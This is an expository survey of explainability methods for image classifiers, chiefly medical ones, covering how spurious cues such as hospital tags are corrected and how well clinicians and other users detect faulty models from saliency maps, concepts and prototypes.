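*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to sugar-beet leaves. The network distinguished healthy leaf samples from infected ones with 99% accuracy, using images that record many more wavelengths than an ordinary photograph. Saliency maps showed that it identified infected samples by the nutrient gel around the leaf. A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, and the researchers retrained the network with a penalty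 for using it.

The corrected network focused on the leaf, often on the disease spots, and its accuracy was 95%. The researchers had no test images without the misleading gel, so they replaced the background in the existing ones. When they filled it with the average colour of the background areas, accuracy was 81% for the original network and 87% for the corrected one. When they used the average colour of the whole images, accuracy was 50% for the original network, equal to guessing, and 82% for the corrected one. This is better evidence than the maps alone because it shows that the network's answers had become less dependent on the background.

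The correction did not always work. A network trained on ordinary colour images still used the background in some decisions, whatever settings the researchers tried. They suspect that ordinary colours contain too little information about the disease for the network to make its decisions without using the gel in the background.

Another way to correct a model is to change its training images. In a separate experiment with simulated users, Schramowski and colleagues planted misleading patches in pictures of clothing, and test accuracy was 48%. Adding one copy of each training picture with the patch randomised raised accuracy to 82%, and adding three copies raised it to 85%, the same as with the penalty. The engineer would add copies of her films with the tag's area scrambled. This method needs no saliency map during training, but she must know what to scramble.

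### A better map with the same mistake

A penalty on explanations could improve the explanation map without changing the concept the model has learned. If the arthritis score jumps once a tag is clearly visible and then stays level, making the tag slightly darker has almost no effect on the score, so the penalty would be close to zero even though the model relies on the tag. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes faithful explanations.

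A saliency map may also be faithful but too coarse to express the correction. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, generated scenes of simple objects in which one class always had a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube was grey in every training image but could be any colour in the test. Training an ordinary network to focus on the relevant objects improved its saliency maps but barely changed its test accuracy, which went from 70.3% to 70.8%. The cube and its colour occupy the same pixels, so focusing on the cube does not stop the network from using its colour. On a larger set with seven classes, the same correction helped more, raising accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%.

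They also built a model that first lists each object's shape, size, colour and material and then classifies the scene from the list. Penalising it for using attributes outside the true class rules raised test accuracy on the smaller set from 81.7% to 91.3%. Instructing it only to never use grey raised accuracy on the class with the grey cube from 53.0% to 83.5%, though accuracy over all classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%.

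This shows the advantage of correcting a model in terms of concepts, but the correction doesn't change what the concepts mean. The researchers simulated the feedback, and they had trained the attribute recogniser in advance and assumed it was nearly perfect. If its signal for "metal" had actually followed shadows, the correction would have changed how much the model used that signal, but the signal would still have followed shadows.

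*Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) tested when penalties against shortcuts succeed. In linear models, the penalties worked if the shortcut was correlated only with known concepts. If it was also correlated with an unknown concept, meaning a relevant one missing from the list of known concepts, every method failed except one that relies on accurate estimates of causal effects. In neural networks, the penalties were less effective even when the shortcut was correlated only with known concepts. An incomplete list of signs could therefore prevent the engineer from removing the tag's influence even after she has identified the tag.

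### Forgetting a prototype

Prototypes offer a simpler way to specify what a model should avoid. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) introduces ProtoPDebug, which shows a person each prototype and the training images that activate it most. The person marks misleading prototypes to forget and can also mark good ones to keep. ProtoPDebug then retrains the network, penalizing similarity to prototypes on the forget list and rewarding similarity to those on the keep list. The person inspects the new prototypes and repeats the process until they find none to reject.

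Bontempelli and colleagues explain in a later version of their paper that simply deleting a bad prototype has much the same drawbacks as deleting an unwanted concept. The forget list helps because it keeps penalising the false cue, so another prototype is less likely to learn it.

In one test, the researchers planted coloured squares in the training images of three bird species. Given one example of each square to forget, the network did as well on clean test images as one trained without squares. An earlier method that penalises prototypes for activating on the wrong pixels did worse, even when it was given an outline of the bird for every training image. An instruction to forget the blue square applies to all images, unlike an outline, which applies to only one.

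Corrections sometimes led to new false cues. In a test on five bird species chosen for their misleading backgrounds, the original network identified one species by tree branches. After a person rejected the branches, the network used a chain that also appeared in the pictures. It took two rounds of corrections to make every prototype acceptable. The average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.62, and the share of the prototypes' activation that fell on the bird rose from 0.68 to 0.88.

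They also trained a network to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays and tested it on films from different collections, which is closer to how a hospital would use a model. Text and other marks on the films had misled the original network. After several rounds of corrections, the F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.54, a large improvement but still far too low for diagnosis. The later version of the paper adds an online experiment in which people without special training gave useful feedback on prototypes. Such people can recognise a coloured square or printed text, but judging whether a shadow in the lung is a valid sign takes medical knowledge.

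Retraining after every correction is slow and usually requires a machine-learning specialist. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to generate many prototype models that are all accurate on the training data. A user who rejects a prototype can then switch to a model without it in real time, which a clinician could do without a specialist's help. The researchers tested this on a bird model with a planted bias and on a skin-cancer model. But the models are guaranteed to be accurate only on the training data, so if nearly every arthritic film in that data carries the tag, the set may not include a model that ignores it.

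## Experiments on whether people notice a wrong model

People have to notice that something is wrong before they can remove a bad prototype or correct a concept. Adebayo and colleagues built models with known faults and showed people explanations of the models to test whether they could notice the faults. Other researchers have since run related experiments with clinicians and with people using concept bottleneck models (CBMs).

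### Models with planted faults

Adebayo and colleagues used three tasks: estimating a child's stage of growth from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task, they added a signal to the training images of one class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. On the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

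A model trained on such images might still ignore the signal, so the researchers tested each model. They took images that lacked the signal and the model did not assign to the signal's class, added the signal, and measured the fraction that the model then assigned to that class. For example, if adding the tag changes the model's answer to "pre-puberty" for 90 of 100 hand films, the model scores 0.90. They called a model faulty if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. This test uses only the model's answers, so it doesn't depend on any of the explanation methods they later tested.

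### Three ways to compare saliency maps

Having both a faulty model and a normal one let the researchers calculate how much a saliency map might help someone tell them apart. They compared maps using a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. They treated scores of 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

- The known-signal measure compares the faulty model's map of a tagged film with an ideal map that marks only the tag. High values are good, because someone who suspects the tag could confirm it.
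- The cause-for-concern measure compares the two models' maps of films without the tag, which are all that an unsuspecting engineer might look at. High values are bad, because the faulty model's maps look normal.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps of tagged films. High values are bad here too, because the normal model also appears to use the tag.

The table gives results for the basic saliency map and for guided backpropagation, which traces the score back through the network and keeps only positive contributions.

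| Signal and film | Type of map | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, hand | Basic | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Tag, hand | Guided | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Tag, knee | Basic | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Tag, knee | Guided | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Blur, hand | Basic | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Blur, hand | Guided | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Blur, knee | Basic | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
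| Blur, knee | Guided | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Guided backpropagation marked a known tag best, but its maps looked the most alike for faulty and normal models. No type of map scored above 0.35 for a known blur on any of the three tasks, so an engineer who correctly suspected the blur would have struggled to confirm it from the maps.

The false alarms are a problem even for an engineer who has found the tag. Although the normal models ignored the tag, their maps for the hand and knee films had a similarity of 0.41–0.63 to the ideal map, which marks only the tag. A bright patch over a tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. Adding and removing the tag, as the researchers did to verify the fault, is a much better test.

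The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. The basic map scored 0.37, which is only weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the two models' maps of untagged films differed. But two normal models might also produce different maps, and the engineer has only one model and no normal copy to compare it with. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps would not reveal an unknown signal, which seems right for someone in her position.

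### Named concepts and influential films

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV. It detected the tag and the stripes when they tested specifically for those concepts, but it did not detect the blur. It was less prone to false alarms than the saliency maps. When they tested only legitimate concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between the scores of faulty and normal models.

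Instead of relying on the user's list, software can propose the concepts by cutting images into segments and testing each one. The researchers tried several ways of cutting up the images, but the software isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

Another method ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. People often check whether the most influential images belong to the same class as the image being examined, as they should if the model has learned sensible features. For tagged films, the faulty models did better on this check than the normal ones, so the check could make a faulty model look more trustworthy. The faulty models probably did better because the most influential images also had the tag and therefore belonged to the tag's class.

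### How 200 people rated the models

The researchers then asked 200 people to assess dog-breed models. Fifty-one were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, 50 others knew the field well, and the rest had little or no familiarity with it. Half the participants received a warning about possible false signals. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

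| What people saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had received a warning and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty model, giving it a median rating of 2. People who received the same warning but saw no explanations gave it a 4. TCAV probably had an advantage because it reports a score for a named concept. Someone who has heard about possible tags and then sees a high score for "tag" has little left to interpret.

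Adebayo and colleagues found that all three kinds of explanation lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 among people who had received no warning, and they marked these results as statistically significant. People in this group who saw saliency maps or TCAV scores also rated the faulty model one point below the normal one. They may have noticed something odd without being sure enough to reject the model. The researchers concluded that none of the methods worked for people who had received no warning, which is true if "worked" means that people rejected the faulty model.

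These differences could also be partly noise. People who were warned but saw only predictions rated the faulty model 4 and the normal one 3, although they had no explanation that could have revealed the fault. Seeing influential training images lowered people's ratings of the normal model too, so the images may simply have made them more cautious.

### Differences that software can find

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues argued in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that the three measures are hard to interpret and can't compare different kinds of explanation. They showed this with artificial saliency maps for a model that relied on a stripe. Ideal maps, which marked exactly what each model used, scored 1.000 on the known-signal measure, but maps of pure noise scored 0.965.

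They instead trained a classifier to take the place of the user. The classifier takes an explanation and predicts whether the model behind it is faulty, and the score is the share of correct predictions. Random guessing gives 0.5. The ideal maps scored 0.82 and the noise scored 0.51.

For each of three planted signals (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image), the researchers trained 100 faulty models and 100 normal ones to recognise simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. The classifier identified faulty models with 72–83% accuracy from saliency maps of flat shapes, and with 99–100% accuracy when the images showed 3D shapes.

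The classifier remained at least 98% accurate even on 3D images that lacked the planted signal and did not belong to the signal's class. Cardozo and colleagues found no obvious sign in the maps for these images that a person could use. They concluded that explanations often contain a lot of information about a model's faults, but in a form that people can't see.

This is consistent with the study of 200 people, because the two experiments measured different things. Cardozo and colleagues tested no human participants. They trained a classifier on 140 models labeled faulty or normal, and the faulty ones all had the same fault that the classifier later had to detect. The engineer could train a similar classifier to look for tags, but she would first have to suspect the tag and build dozens of models with and without it. Once she suspected the tag, she could instead add it to some films and see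 whether the diagnosis changes. The score is therefore more useful for comparing explanation methods than for estimating what a person would notice.

### Accurate details that distract

Explanations can also make people trust a faulty model more. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that Black male law graduates would fail the bar exam and all other graduates would pass. Because most candidates pass, the model was 93.7% accurate, slightly below the 94.8% it would have achieved by predicting that everyone would pass.

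The researchers recruited 83 people online and showed each eight candidates. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and some background about the model, including the prestigious university that had supposedly developed it. Another also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw charts of the candidate's grades and other attributes as well, along with three similar candidates. The information was correct but didn't reveal how the model made its decisions. For example, the researchers showed the similar candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions for them, which would have made the pattern easier to see.

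People who saw the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it in 89.3% of cases, compared with 75.3% for the other two groups. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Three of the 83 participants partly worked out what the model used, and nobody worked it out completely.

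The experiment shows that someone can feel better informed after reading accurate information unrelated to the fault. The engineer could make the same mistake if a vendor gave her a long report on the network's accuracy and training films but left out any mention of the tags. The experiment doesn't show that people would ignore a useful explanation, because eight predictions may be too few to discover a rule, and the researchers deliberately left out statistics that would have revealed it.

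### Clinicians with a biased assistant

Doctors may be better able than online participants to recognise a wrong diagnosis or see that a model is relying on the wrong part of an X-ray. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested how much this helps in a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023.

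Each participant received up to nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. Two cases came without AI advice, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. In the remaining case, according to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, the advice came from a hypothetical colleague. About half the participants also saw heatmaps, a form of saliency map, with the AI predictions.

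*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes one of the biased models, which gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density. A picture in e-HAIL's version of the article, from the University of Michigan, shows a patient without pneumonia whose heatmap highlighted areas outside the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

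Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed with each kind of advice.

| Advice | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps therefore recovered about 2.3 points of the accuracy lost because of the biased model, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). A moderate benefit is still possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

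Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. With the model biased by age, a clinician would have to notice that the highlighted area lay over bone, remember that bone density falls with age, and infer that the model was using age as a proxy for pneumonia. The clinician might also assume that the highlighting was just imprecise.

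The participants had to diagnose patients and were not looking for a fault in the model. Each saw only three biased predictions, mixed with others from a standard model. An engineer looking through hundreds of heatmaps for patients over 80 would have a much better chance of finding the pattern. The results are better evidence of whether explanations protect a clinician who is treating a patient than of whether they are useful in an audit.

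### Where doctors look when the advice is unsafe

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tested whether doctors pay more attention to explanations when the AI's advice is dangerous. Nineteen intensive-care physicians wearing eye-tracking glasses treated a mannequin in a simulated hospital room. They chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw a fictional AI's recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and could change their doses.

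The physicians' gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. That difference was not clear, but with only 19 physicians, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

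The physicians' final doses of the blood-pressure drug were much further from the AI's recommendation when it was unsafe. They probably recognised the danger from their own knowledge of safe doses, which is often possible when the fault appears in the answer itself. A network that relies on the hospital's tag is harder to catch this way, because most of its diagnoses are correct.

The physicians gave the explanations an average usefulness rating of 3.2 out of 4. But for each kind of explanation, their rating did not correlate with how often they had looked at it. Attention is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, because someone can glance at a useful explanation or stare at a confusing one.

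Doctors may pay more useful attention to an explanation when they can check it directly against the image. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) tested this for chest X-rays. Readers judged whether each film showed fluid around the lungs, with 18 correct and 6 incorrect suggestions from an AI. Each film always came with the same suggestion, so the films with incorrect suggestions may also have been harder or easier to read than the others, which makes it difficult to tell whether people were responding to the error or to the film.

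### What clinicians like and what helps them

The gap between ratings and behaviour also appears in the wider literature. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The reviewers rated only eight of the studies as having a low risk of bias, partly because many had few participants, with a median of ten clinicians.

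Clinicians usually liked the explanations. Of the 33 studies that explicitly measured understanding, 25 found that explanations improved it, and 24 of the 33 that measured trust found an increase. Of the 22 studies of practical usefulness, 20 had positive results. But only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the AI got wrong. Two of these found that explanations helped, two that they did harm, one found no effect, and one had mixed results.

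Trust can rise for the wrong reasons, so it is a poor measure of whether people notice a fault. If the hospital's network relies on a tag but its saliency maps happen to highlight the joint, a radiologist will trust it more and be less likely to look for the tag. People may also misjudge their own understanding. In one of the better studies in the review, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the explanations.

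The review also describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and saliency maps. The last increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons saw the maps after the predictions, so some of that increase could also have come from looking at the scan again. When the maps led surgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong.

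More detail didn't necessarily help either. In a study of breast-cancer diagnosis with 28 clinicians, adding layers of explanation made the AI's advice harder to understand and reduced diagnostic accuracy. Ud Din and colleagues also discuss an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, which they left out of their main analysis because its explanations were hand-designed. Heatmaps, with or without numerical details, didn't reduce the radiologists' reliance on incorrect AI suggestions.

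A rough comparison of three small studies of prostate MRI suggests that some kinds of explanation may work better than others. In one, ten radiologists rated saliency maps and similar methods poorly, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. In another, such methods did not improve ten radiologists' detection of lesions. In the third, seven radiologists used interactive explanations based on clinical concepts. They reported better understanding and trust, and they were more accurate at scoring how suspicious a lesion looked.

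Ud Din and colleagues take this as evidence that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one. That is plausible, since radiologists already describe lesions using clinical concepts. But the studies had different designs, and with seven to ten readers each, a few unusually good or bad readers could have changed the results. No result described in the review shows that concepts helped radiologists discover that a prostate model relied on a shortcut.

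Explanations that make clinicians compare alternatives also had promising results. In one experiment, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis and became more accurate and better at judging when to trust the AI. In another, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. These designs may help because they give clinicians a reason to doubt the AI's answer, whereas a heatmap mostly illustrates that answer.

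### People correcting concept values

CBMs give people something more specific to check. If a model predicts that a bird's chest has no stripes, anyone who can see stripes there can tell that it is wrong. But Koh and colleagues corrected the model's errors automatically, so their experiments could not show whether people would find them.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested this with 12 people trained in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a CBM that was right about seven of them. They could see the model's values for clinical concepts such as "plaque" and "scale", and change any value with a slider. Half the group also saw saliency maps.

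Seven of the 12 experts used the sliders, making 93 changes. Their diagnosis matched the model's original answer 65.6% of the time on images where they changed something, compared with 81.8% on the other images. Furby and colleagues suggest that making changes helped the experts trust the model about as much as its 70% accuracy justified. But the experts chose which images to make changes on, and they may have used the sliders mostly when they already disagreed with the model.

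Changing the concept values with sliders did not clearly improve the experts' diagnoses. Experts who used the sliders were 78.6% accurate, compared with 78.0% for those who did not. Their changes generally made the concept values more accurate, but the model's own diagnosis mostly did not improve, apparently because the model weighted the concepts differently than the experts did. Someone who corrects a concept properly and still gets a wrong answer might doubt the correction instead of the model.

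The researchers also ran a larger experiment in which 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played the card game Blackjack with advice from a CBM. The model's concepts included the total value of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. Some players got advice from a version trained on aces and sevens with a different design from those in the game, so it often misread these cards. Its advice was correct 81.3% of the time in tests, compared with 98.9% for the accurate version.

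This fault was planted in the concepts themselves, and players could see its effects by looking at their cards. Of the 243 changes people made to concept values, 65% were on the faulty version. As players played more games, they changed fewer values that were already correct but kept correcting wrong ones at a steady rate. They were evidently good at spotting individual errors, but a player could correct a misread seven each time without realising that the model misread aces and sevens in general.

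Players who saw concept values chose the best move more often than those who saw only the advice. Letting players change the values did not significantly improve their choices further, although those who made changes agreed with the model more often. Furby and colleagues warn that this could mean they trusted the model too much. Adjusting a model until it gives a sensible answer may make someone feel that they understand it, even if the model will make the same mistake in the next game.

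### When concepts help people catch errors

The clearest evidence that concept values help people catch wrong answers comes from a larger study, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), which ran two experiments with a total of 705 participants. In one, people decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other they identified which of two species a sparrow belonged to. Everyone classified ten items and received no feedback on their answers. For those with AI support, the model was right about eight items and wrong about two.

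One group of participants had no AI support, a second saw only the model's answer, and a third also saw whether the model had detected each of six concepts, such as "time pressure" or "reply request" in an email. A fourth group could change the concepts and see how the answer changed.

People classified 76% of the emails correctly without AI and 81% when they saw only its answer. Both groups that saw concepts reached 83%, which was not significantly better than 81%. The difference was larger for emails the model had classified wrongly. People who saw concepts they could not change got 68% of these right, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. This difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.047), and each participant saw only two such emails. Still, it is the kind of benefit the makers of CBMs hoped for. Someone who reads a demand for payment within the hour, and sees that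 the model has not detected "time pressure", has a specific reason to doubt its answer.

Across the two experiments, Bogani and colleagues found that CBMs improved on an answer-only AI when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify and people actively used the controls. A faint bone spur on an X-ray may meet the first condition but not the second. The researchers also found signs that wrong concept values reduced people's trust in the model, which is appropriate if the model is unreliable.

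In all these experiments with CBMs, people could detect an error because the concept value disagreed with what they saw. If the engineer's network predicts a spur because of the hospital's tag, and the spur is really there, a radiologist will see no disagreement and won't notice that the network relied on the tag.

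## Audits that test clinicians' own concepts

Clinicians have names for the signs that support a diagnosis. An auditor can take those signs from a textbook, look for each one inside a model, and check whether it raises or lowers the score for the right diseases. These audits examine models trained on real patients' images, without a planted signal to show what the correct result would be. The auditor can investigate a result that contradicts the textbook, but if the result agrees, she still has to rule out that the agreement came from her example images or from another model that supplied the names.

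### Grading eye disease

Kim and colleagues did an early audit of this kind on their diabetic retinopathy model, which grades photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors look for different signs at different grades, so the researchers calculated separate TCAV scores for each grade. At grade 4, the most severe, the scores were high for signs that doctors associate with that grade and low for a sign they do not.

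One of the signs on the doctors' list was scarring from laser treatment. The scars are good evidence that a patient has had severe disease, but they come from the treatment, like the chest drain in a patient with a collapsed lung. A model that relied on them at grade 4 would match the doctors' list but could still miss severe disease in someone who has never been treated. A sign that doctors use can therefore still be a proxy for the disease.

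At grade 1, microaneurysms, which are typical of mild disease, had high TCAV scores, but so did the aneurysms that point to a higher grade. Kim and colleagues linked this to the model's tendency to mistake grade 1 for grade 2. That explanation is plausible but incomplete. A high TCAV score at grade 1 means that a sign tends to raise the model's score for grade 1, whereas over-grading means that the score for grade 2 is too high relative to the score for grade 1. The aneurysms could raise both scores and raise the grade 2 score more, but the grade 1 result alone cannot show this.

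The difference affects the repair the doctor wanted, which was to give these aneurysms less weight at grade 1. If an engineer reduced only their effect on the grade 1 score, that score would fall on images that show them, and the model might choose grade 2 even more often. The engineer would first need to measure the aneurysms' effect on both scores, then check whether the change reduced the errors. The audit was still useful because it gave the doctor a specific disagreement to discuss, and the model's known errors gave her a reason to take that disagreement seriously.

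### Agreement on skin lesions

Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, reported much closer agreement with clinicians. They examined a network trained on 9,640 images to distinguish melanoma, ordinary moles and seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They took the network from a successful entry to a 2017 competition rather than training it themselves. One of the researchers worked in two university dermatology departments.

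They took their concepts from two public collections whose images were already labeled for signs that dermatologists use. One had 200 images, and they used 823 from the other. The signs included irregular streaks at the edge of a lesion, a hazy blue-white patch (blue-whitish veil), and a grid of brown lines (pigment network). For each sign, they trained 20 concept activation vectors (CAVs) on different samples of the images and compared their TCAV scores with those of 50 vectors trained on random labels.

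The results matched textbook dermatology. With the larger collection, typical pigment networks and regular dots raised the score for ordinary moles, while atypical networks, irregular streaks and the blue-whitish veil lowered it. These effects were reversed for the melanoma score. The researchers also sorted test images along some of the vectors, and the top-ranked images appeared to show the corresponding sign. They concluded that the network uses disease-related concepts in much the same way as dermatologists.

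### What it would have taken to find disagreement

This agreement is less informative than it looks, because irregular streaks are a sign of melanoma and the example images with streaks will therefore include more melanomas than those without. If 80 of 100 images with streaks show melanoma, and 20 of 100 images without streaks do, a vector that represented only "melanoma" would correctly classify 160 of the 200 images as having or lacking streaks. Its TCAV score for melanoma would also be high, because a step towards "melanoma" raises the network's melanoma score. Any reasonably accurate network could produce this result, even if it had learned nothing about streaks.

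As with the hospital's tag, the auditor could avoid this by building the vector from images with a single diagnosis, in this case melanomas with and without irregular streaks. If the vector still separated the two groups well and raised the melanoma score, she would have much better evidence that the network uses streaks. She may have trouble finding enough images, since the smaller collection contained only 40 melanomas.

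The keratosis results are another reason for doubt. Most of the signs affected the keratosis score much as they affected the melanoma score, although keratosis is harmless. Lucieri and colleagues cited earlier medical work that found network-like structures, dots and blue-grey areas in keratoses, which may well explain the similarity. But vectors that represented "unlike an ordinary mole" would produce a similar pattern. The audit would have been a harder test if a dermatologist had written down whether each sign should raise or lower the score for each disease before seeing any scores.

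The researchers also excluded any sign in the smaller collection whose classifier was less than 55% accurate. This was sensible, because a vector that barely detects a sign can't give a meaningful score. They attributed the low accuracies to the small number of examples, but the network may also never have learned some of these signs. A list of textbook signs that the network seems to lack would be as useful for an audit as the scores for the signs it has.

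Finally, they tested only dermatologists' signs and the lesion's symmetry and colours, so the audit could not have shown that the network relied on rulers, plasters or ink. Such cues are worth testing because they were easier to detect than the clinical signs in the activations of Nicolson and colleagues' melanoma classifier. Lucieri and colleagues suggested that methods for discovering concepts automatically might reveal unexpected biases.

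### Searching a network by name

Fraunhofer HHI's *SemanticLens*, which a Berlin research institute published in August 2025, starts with the network's components instead of the auditor's list. It works in several steps:

1. For each component, such as a neuron, the software collects the image patches that activate it most strongly.
2. An image-and-text model such as CLIP converts these patches into a vector that represents the component.
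3. The auditor types a concept, such as "blue-whitish veil". The image-and-text model converts the words into a vector in the same space, and the software finds the components with the most similar vectors.
4. A separate calculation estimates how much each component contributed to a particular prediction.
5. The auditor compares the components with the concepts she expected and sorts them into valid, spurious and unexpected.

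The last step addresses a weakness of TCAV. Suppose the engineer searches the arthritis network for "bone spur" and "narrowed joint space" but doesn't think of the hospital's tag. A neuron that responds to the tag would probably match neither term, so it would remain in the unexpected group. If it also contributed strongly to arthritis diagnoses, she would have good reason to look at its image patches, where she would easily recognise the printed letters.

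This works only if the model has a separate component for the tag. A neuron that responds to both spurs and tags might match "bone spur" well enough to pass. As with prototypes, weaker activations may also come from something else. Auditors can apply the method to any component, including the features of a sparse autoencoder, which are meant to separate such mixtures.

Fraunhofer HHI gives the example of asking whether a network has learned that a blue-whitish veil is associated with melanoma. The search can find a neuron for the veil, but the auditor also needs evidence that this neuron makes the network more likely to report melanoma.

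### What the person still decides

Fraunhofer HHI proposes using the method to check a melanoma classifier against the ABCDE rule. The letters stand for asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving, the signs to look for in a suspicious mole. The rule was written for examining patients, so the auditor has to translate it into features an image can show. A single photograph can't show that a mole has changed, for example, so the auditor must either leave out "evolving" or choose a visible substitute. That choice affects whether the classifier appears to follow the rule.

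"Diameter" is also awkward because judging a mole's size from a photograph requires some indication of scale, such as a ruler. A component that detects rulers might help the classifier measure the mole, or it might be a shortcut, since doctors more often place a ruler beside a lesion that worries them. The component's image patches would look the same in both cases. To distinguish them, the auditor could keep the lesion unchanged and add or remove the ruler, or change its markings.

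The software can therefore search with little human input, but people must decide which concepts are valid and what to do about a bad component. Fraunhofer HHI mentions removing the component and cleaning the training data as options. Removal is quicker, but other components may carry the same information, as happens with unwanted concepts in a concept bottleneck model (CBM). The engineer should test the repaired network on images with and without the cue before trusting it.

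### When the second model misreads a term

The names are only as reliable as the image-and-text model that supplies them. Suppose this model responds mainly to the word "blue" in "blue-whitish veil". A neuron that detects blue ink on the skin could then be given that name, and the auditor would count a shortcut as a valid sign. Conversely, a neuron that does detect the veil could end up in the unexpected group.

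The first mistake is more dangerous because people have less reason to inspect a component with a reassuring name. They do inspect unexpected components, so a dermatologist would probably recognise the veil and correct the name. As a precaution, the auditor could show a dermatologist the image patches for some of the valid components with the names hidden, ask her what they have in common, and compare her answer with the software's. The auditor could concentrate on the components that contribute most to the diagnosis.

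Training the image-and-text model on medical material should reduce such mistakes. MONET, described in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, learned from about 105,000 skin images paired with descriptions from the medical literature. Given a term, it scores how strongly the concept is present in an image, so it can label a large collection without dermatologists having to mark every image. Board-certified dermatologists checked the quality of its labels.

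MONET's developers also used it to audit more than 70,000 skin images, comparing the concepts found in malignant and benign lesions. An audit like this can reveal a possible shortcut before anyone trains a classifier. If ink marks were more common beside malignant lesions, for instance, a network could learn to use them. But the audit describes only the images, and two networks trained on the same images may rely on different cues, so each network would still need testing. A medical image-and-text model could also learn the shortcut itself if its training literature tended to show ink beside lesions described as melanoma.

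### How a sparse autoencoder works

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things because a network may need to represent more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate these concepts by rewriting the activations as a longer list of features, with only a few active at once. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, describe a common version. If *x* is the list of activations, the encoder calculates the features *z*, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the activations as *x̂*:

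*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *W*ₔ*z* + *b*

The matrices *W*ₑ and *W*ₔ and the lists *b* and *c* are learned. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or has a positive value. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activations. The second term penalises the total activity of the features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

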